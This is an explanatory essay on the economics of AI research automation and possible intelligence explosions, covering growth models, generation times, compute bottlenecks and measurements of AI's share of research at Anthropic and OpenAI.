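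## Can AI research speed itself up?

An AI system that can do AI research could help design its own successor, which a spinning jenny could not. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much AI improves when its work is put back into AI research. Economists have recently broken these returns down into quantities that are measurable in principle.

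### An equation for self-improvement

The standard model starts from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers lose by working in parallel, when they duplicate each other's work or wait for it. If λ is 1, they lose nothing, and if it is 0.5, twice as many researchers achieve only 1.41 times as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 1.41.

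For AI research, *A* becomes the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given computer can do. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays the same. Doubling *A* then doubles *L* too, and the equation becomes

yearly increase in *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

The constant *k* includes the effect of the fixed number of computers. The same equation describes hyperbolic growth in a whole economy. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. The table compares two invented cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

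| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.3) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| 3rd | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| 4th | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| 10th | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | Under 5 years | 30 years |
| Infinite efficiency | After 5 years and 4 months | Never |

In the accelerating case, each doubling of efficiency makes the larger AI workforce 1.74 times as productive, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the result by 1.41. Growth therefore speeds up by 23 per cent with each doubling. If the two values are swapped, growth slows by 19 per cent with each doubling, even though AI systems still do all the research and improve themselves.

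For American technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse used a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. With those values, *r* would be −0.65, and each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before. An explosion in AI research would therefore require ideas about software to be much easier to keep finding than ideas in general.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the researchers in this model become more numerous but not more intelligent, so it describes an explosion of labour. He suggests treating the model as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Yudkowsky considers this effect the most important, and nobody has a good model of it.

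### How long each round takes

In the standard equation, growth that outpaces every exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. Suppose an AI system's capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. It rises about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, yet capability remains finite in every future month.

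The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in rounds. Developers design a model, train it, test it and then use it to help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

The table shows why this matters by comparing two imaginary projects. In the first, each round doubles capability and takes half as long as the last, so the rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. In the second, every round takes 12 months, but capability multiplies by 2, 4, 16 and 256 in successive rounds.

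| Round | Doubling time in both projects | Shrinking rounds: end of round | Capability | Fixed rounds: end of round | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Month 12 | 2 | Month 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | Month 18 | 4 | Month 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 months | Month 21 | 8 | Month 36 | 128 |
| 4 | 1.5 months | Month 22.5 | 16 | Month 48 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 0.75 months | Month 23.25 | 32 | Month 60 | 2.1 billion |
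| Infinite | – | Month 24 | Infinite | Never | – |

The shrinking rounds add up to 24 months, so that project completes infinitely many of them within two years. The project with fixed rounds completes only two in that time, though it improves far more in each one. Both projects have doubling times of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so someone tracking only the doubling time could not tell which one would grow to infinity within two years.

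Making each round shorter than the last is also not enough to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. If each round lasts 12 months divided by its number, the first five last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. Ten rounds then take about three years, a hundred take just over five, and a thousand take seven and a half. The total grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds are never complete. Roodman's economy that moves in steps of one generation avoids infinity for the same reason.

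Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions, in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

If rounds can get only so short, he expects growth to accelerate for a while, settle into a new and faster exponential, and later level off as AI systems approach some limit. The middle of this path is much like one of Hanson's transitions, in which one steady growth rate replaces another. If rounds stopped shrinking at one month and each still doubled capability, for example, capability would rise about 4,000-fold a year. Even a fixed tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress every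 year.

Early measurements can't settle whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop, and weak returns at one stage may be followed by strong returns later. Ord accepts that rising returns are some evidence of an explosion, but he wants AI companies to report their generation times as well.

### Estimates of the return to research

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for better software, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. The loops with higher odds also take longer to complete each round, because factories take longer to build than programs.

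In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at its current pace, into one year. Their estimate depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns fall after that, and how far today's software is from the limits of efficiency. It is an informed judgement, since nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

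Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead ask what would have to be true today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many AI tests into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues without more staff or computers, is

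return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, or λ/β in Jones's equation. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because, each year, the computing power needed for a given result has fallen to a third while research staff and chips have roughly tripled. The factor of 6.5 converts efficiency into index points, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if one extra index point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

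The paper compares this with experience at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

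This comparison depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would lower the result to about 4 per cent a point. But they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that software efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. Their calculation therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration before late 2026 look unlikely, but it is a weak guide to the next few years.

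### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Most ideas in AI research need testing, which requires chips. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of models it released. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out from data on leading AI companies. Labour and computing power could easily replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another that assumed useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

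A different argument concerns the ideas themselves. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5-fold. Some improvements may therefore work only with enough computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

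Here *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. However, researchers may have found so many methods suited to large models because their employers kept building larger ones. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for other methods and find them.

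Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, they argue that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. This loop could relieve a chip shortage, but only as fast as manufacturers can make chips.

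Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that researchers can do only so much at once, even with plenty of chips, and that this could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and adding researchers does not shorten that wait. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Trammell's report.

An experiment could help settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as much of either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar survey of the company's researchers. To keep their best coding agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent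 of its staff. This suggests that computing power is scarce, since a tenth of it is worth about as much to a team as 13 per cent of its people.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude at least collaborated closely in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did not run any measured area by itself.

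The method has weaknesses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Nobody outside the company had checked the ratings. A steep rise could also mean that many tasks were already close to AL4 and reached it at about the same time. The index measures who does the work, which may change a lot before the work gets much faster.

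OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

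The choice of what to work on has changed least. In some projects, AI systems propose and test their own ideas, according to the *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them are less reliable than these counts. In an experiment in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may not have got better at judging their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised this objection to Anthropic's use of staff surveys and warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

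### Whether progress has become faster

Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published a different assessment in November. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

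The main evidence is a series of test scores for every model Anthropic has built, including three that were better than anything the public had seen. The scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, so if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

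This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but readers cannot check most of it. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed much of the evidence that METR found most convincing, saying it might help competitors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that the company was about to go public and hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. METR acknowledges that outsiders have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Its estimate also covers only skills that are easy to test.

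If the doubling is real, research work itself must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Linch (2026) makes this point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* to show that the doubling understates AI's contribution. With a λ of 0.5, for example, research labour would have to quadruple to double the pace. But this is also a reason to doubt an explosion, because it means much of the extra labour never turns into progress.

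If AI tools gave researchers a large one-off boost, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a spurt could also end when the parts of training that AI cannot improve become bottlenecks.

Public figures show no clear break in the trend. The best model scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. On Cunningham's figures, a four- or fivefold yearly increase in training computing power and the threefold gain in software efficiency would together add 16 to 18 points a year, which is enough to explain the rise without additional help from AI.

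Some people saw an acceleration in the same index earlier in 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay posted online, argued that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview, but one model is weak evidence of a new trend. Ramez Naam took the opposite view in a September 2026 essay, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures show success rates doubling since March, though they may cover different tasks from the earlier results.

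METR's finding and Epoch AI's steady trend could both be right. METR saw models that Anthropic had not released, and a company can improve faster than before while catching up with its rivals. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and stays that way, the public index should eventually rise faster too, unless rivals slow down or the gains do not reach the models Anthropic sells.

Another common measure, METR's time horizon, needs careful interpretation. It is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord notes that this number could go to infinity when a system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work. Such a system might still learn new things slowly or lack originality.

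Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose tracking what happens inside companies, such as how they divide research spending between equipment and people. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. The most useful evidence would be progress that keeps accelerating over several generations of models while the numbers of staff and chips grow no faster than before.

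### Faster AI research and faster growth

AI research could accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve AI software, and many of these are easy to practise because a computer can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in such narrow skills, along with parts of mathematics and programming. Medicine, management and construction depend on other abilities, which may require data that better software cannot supply.

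*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI system needs a source of problems to become good at solving them, and that this source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. If so, even fully automated research inside a data centre would not produce an all-round superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might get round this limit by discovering how to learn from far fewer examples, which would make every other skill easier to acquire.

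So far the wider effects are small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. These answers mostly reflect how firms use AI now, so they are weak evidence of what far more capable systems could do.

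Economists also distinguish faster research from faster growth. Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, but that result includes the effects of automation outside software and of the extra research that higher output paid for. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not transform growth by itself, but that automating production would, even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. On that view, an economic leap depends more on when AI systems can run factories, power stations and mines than on how quickly they can improve their own software.
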